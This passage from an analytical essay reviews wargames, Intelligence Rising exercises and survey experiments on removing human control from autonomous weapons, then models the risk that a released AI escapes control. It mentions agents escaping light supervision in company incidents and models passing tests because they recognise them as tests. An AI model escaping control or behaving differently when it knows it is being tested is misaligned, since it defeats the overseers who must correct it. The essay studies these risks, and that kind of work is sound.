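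### People in charge of autonomous weapons

Wargames with human players come closest to testing whether people loosen control under pressure. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, two sides with large autonomous forces confronted each other in East Asia. Players could change how much autonomy their systems had, and did so to signal resolve. The systems' speed then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

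A wargame player who gives military systems more autonomy to look determined is acting like the driver in Herman Kahn's game of chicken, who throws away the steering wheel to show that he can't swerve. In a real crisis, though, the other side might not notice the added autonomy. RAND's researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones because they put lives at risk. If so, a state that wants to look determined has a reason to keep people on the front line, but not necessarily to keep them in control of the weapons.

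This was a single game, so it shows that such escalation can happen but not how often. The players also knew the game was about autonomous systems, which may have encouraged them to experiment with the settings.

Lamparth and colleagues had enough teams of experts to compare different conditions. Before anything had gone wrong, each team set rules for using the AI weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and varied how well its crew had been trained. Neither change had a detectable effect on what the experts chose.

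That result is worrying if it is right, because the case for human control rests partly on people being more careful with unreliable weapons. But if the 48 teams were divided evenly, each comparison was between two groups of 24. If about half of one group approved the weapon, a difference of less than about 28 percentage points in the other group's approval rate could plausibly be due to chance, so the game could easily have missed a moderate effect.

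After the weapon in the game killed Chinese sailors by mistake, the teams of experts responded differently depending on whether China seemed to want escalation or calm. The researchers did not vary whether China had released weapons of its own, so the game can't show whether that would have changed the Americans' rules.

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about races to build advanced AI, in which teams act for governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games held over four years. In these games, races repeatedly made the imagined world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements, which then came under strain, and cyber security strongly affected who stayed ahead.

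The teams' agreements count against the view that competition always overwhelms restraint, at least among people willing to spend a day thinking about AI risk. The disasters are weaker evidence because the rules and the facilitators determine how dangerous the technology is in the game. A catastrophe therefore partly reflects what the designers already believed. The findings are also the facilitators' impressions rather than results of a controlled comparison.

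### What people say when a rival has the weapons

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a rival. Respondents read randomly assigned versions of a story, so any consistent difference in their answers must come from what the versions say differently. Michael Horowitz used two such experiments with Americans in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Earlier polls had found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons, but had asked about them without any context. Horowitz's respondents were significantly more willing to support the United States developing these weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so.

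This is the most direct evidence that rivalry weakens opposition to release, but it concerns development, and a country can build an autonomous weapon without using it, or use it only with a person approving each shot. Horowitz found much greater support for using the weapons when that would protect American troops. In the two-state game, protecting troops corresponds to a larger advantage from release, *a*, which would tempt a state even if its rival kept people in the loop.

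A rival can also frighten people into giving way by releasing weapons from human control. For *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia. In versions where an automated launch system backed Russia's nuclear threat, respondents tended to find the threat more credible and were more willing to back down. Payne regards the finding as troubling for stability in a crisis. It suggests that a state could gain by giving up human control of its most dangerous weapons, provided the other side believed it had done so.

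Americans in one study wanted to match a rival's weapons before any crisis began, while British respondents in the other were more inclined to yield once they faced a nuclear threat. Both responses reward the state that moves first, but only matching the rival's weapons produces an arms race.

None of these respondents held a command. The MPs are closer to power than the public, but they too were answering a questionnaire and would not have had to explain a nuclear war or a surrender to their constituents. The surveys also told respondents plainly what the rival had done. A real government would have to infer this from wreckage, reaction times and intercepted messages, and may already have assumed the worst.

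### How large the risk of escape might be

None of this evidence supports a numerical range for *p*, the probability in the two-state game that a released AI escapes control. The company incidents make it hard to believe that *p* is zero for a capable agent under light supervision. But nobody has published the number of comparable trials, so we cannot tell from these incidents whether *p* is nearer one in a million or one in ten for a military system. The simulated crises mostly measure what an AI chooses when it is allowed to choose anything.

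Good behaviour in a short series of tests would not show that release is worth the risk either. In the two-state game, with a disaster set at a loss of 1,000 points, release stopped being advantageous once *p* passed about 2 per cent. A state would need about 150 independent trials without an escape, all under conditions like those of war, to be reasonably confident that *p* was below that level.

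A model might also pass because it recognised that it was being tested. Cobben and colleagues looked for signs of this in the written reasoning of ten models and found them in only 0.34 per cent of samples, which suggests that it rarely affected their benchmark. The finding is weaker evidence about tests of an AI with weapons, because a model may find it easier to tell a test range from a battlefield, and could do so without writing it down.

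In any case, a model's *p* probably varies with its circumstances. A deadline greatly changed how aggressive GPT-5.2 was, an assigned goal did the same for League and Dawson's players, and a sentence or two changed how readily other models escalated. Those changes affected aggression rather than obedience, but they give a ministry good reason to distrust a figure measured in peacetime.

In the two-state game, each AI escapes independently of the other. But rivals may train their systems on much the same text and by similar methods, so the two might fail together. If both would fail in exactly the same circumstances, then once one state has released its AI, the other can release too without adding to the danger. With *p* at 5 per cent and a disaster counted as a loss of 1,000, holding was always best in the original game. If the two AIs fail together, a state still does better to hold when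 its rival holds, but when its rival has released, it gets 0 by releasing and −20 by holding, so it should release. This makes the game a stag hunt.

The evidence on whether different models share weaknesses is mixed. All eight models in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* became more likely to escalate under the same priming, and seven of the eight that Jensen and colleagues tested chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. But when models played the same prisoner's dilemmas, one nearly always cooperated and another almost never did. A state could test its own AI to learn something about how its rival's would fail, but it would be unwise to assume that both would fail at the same time.
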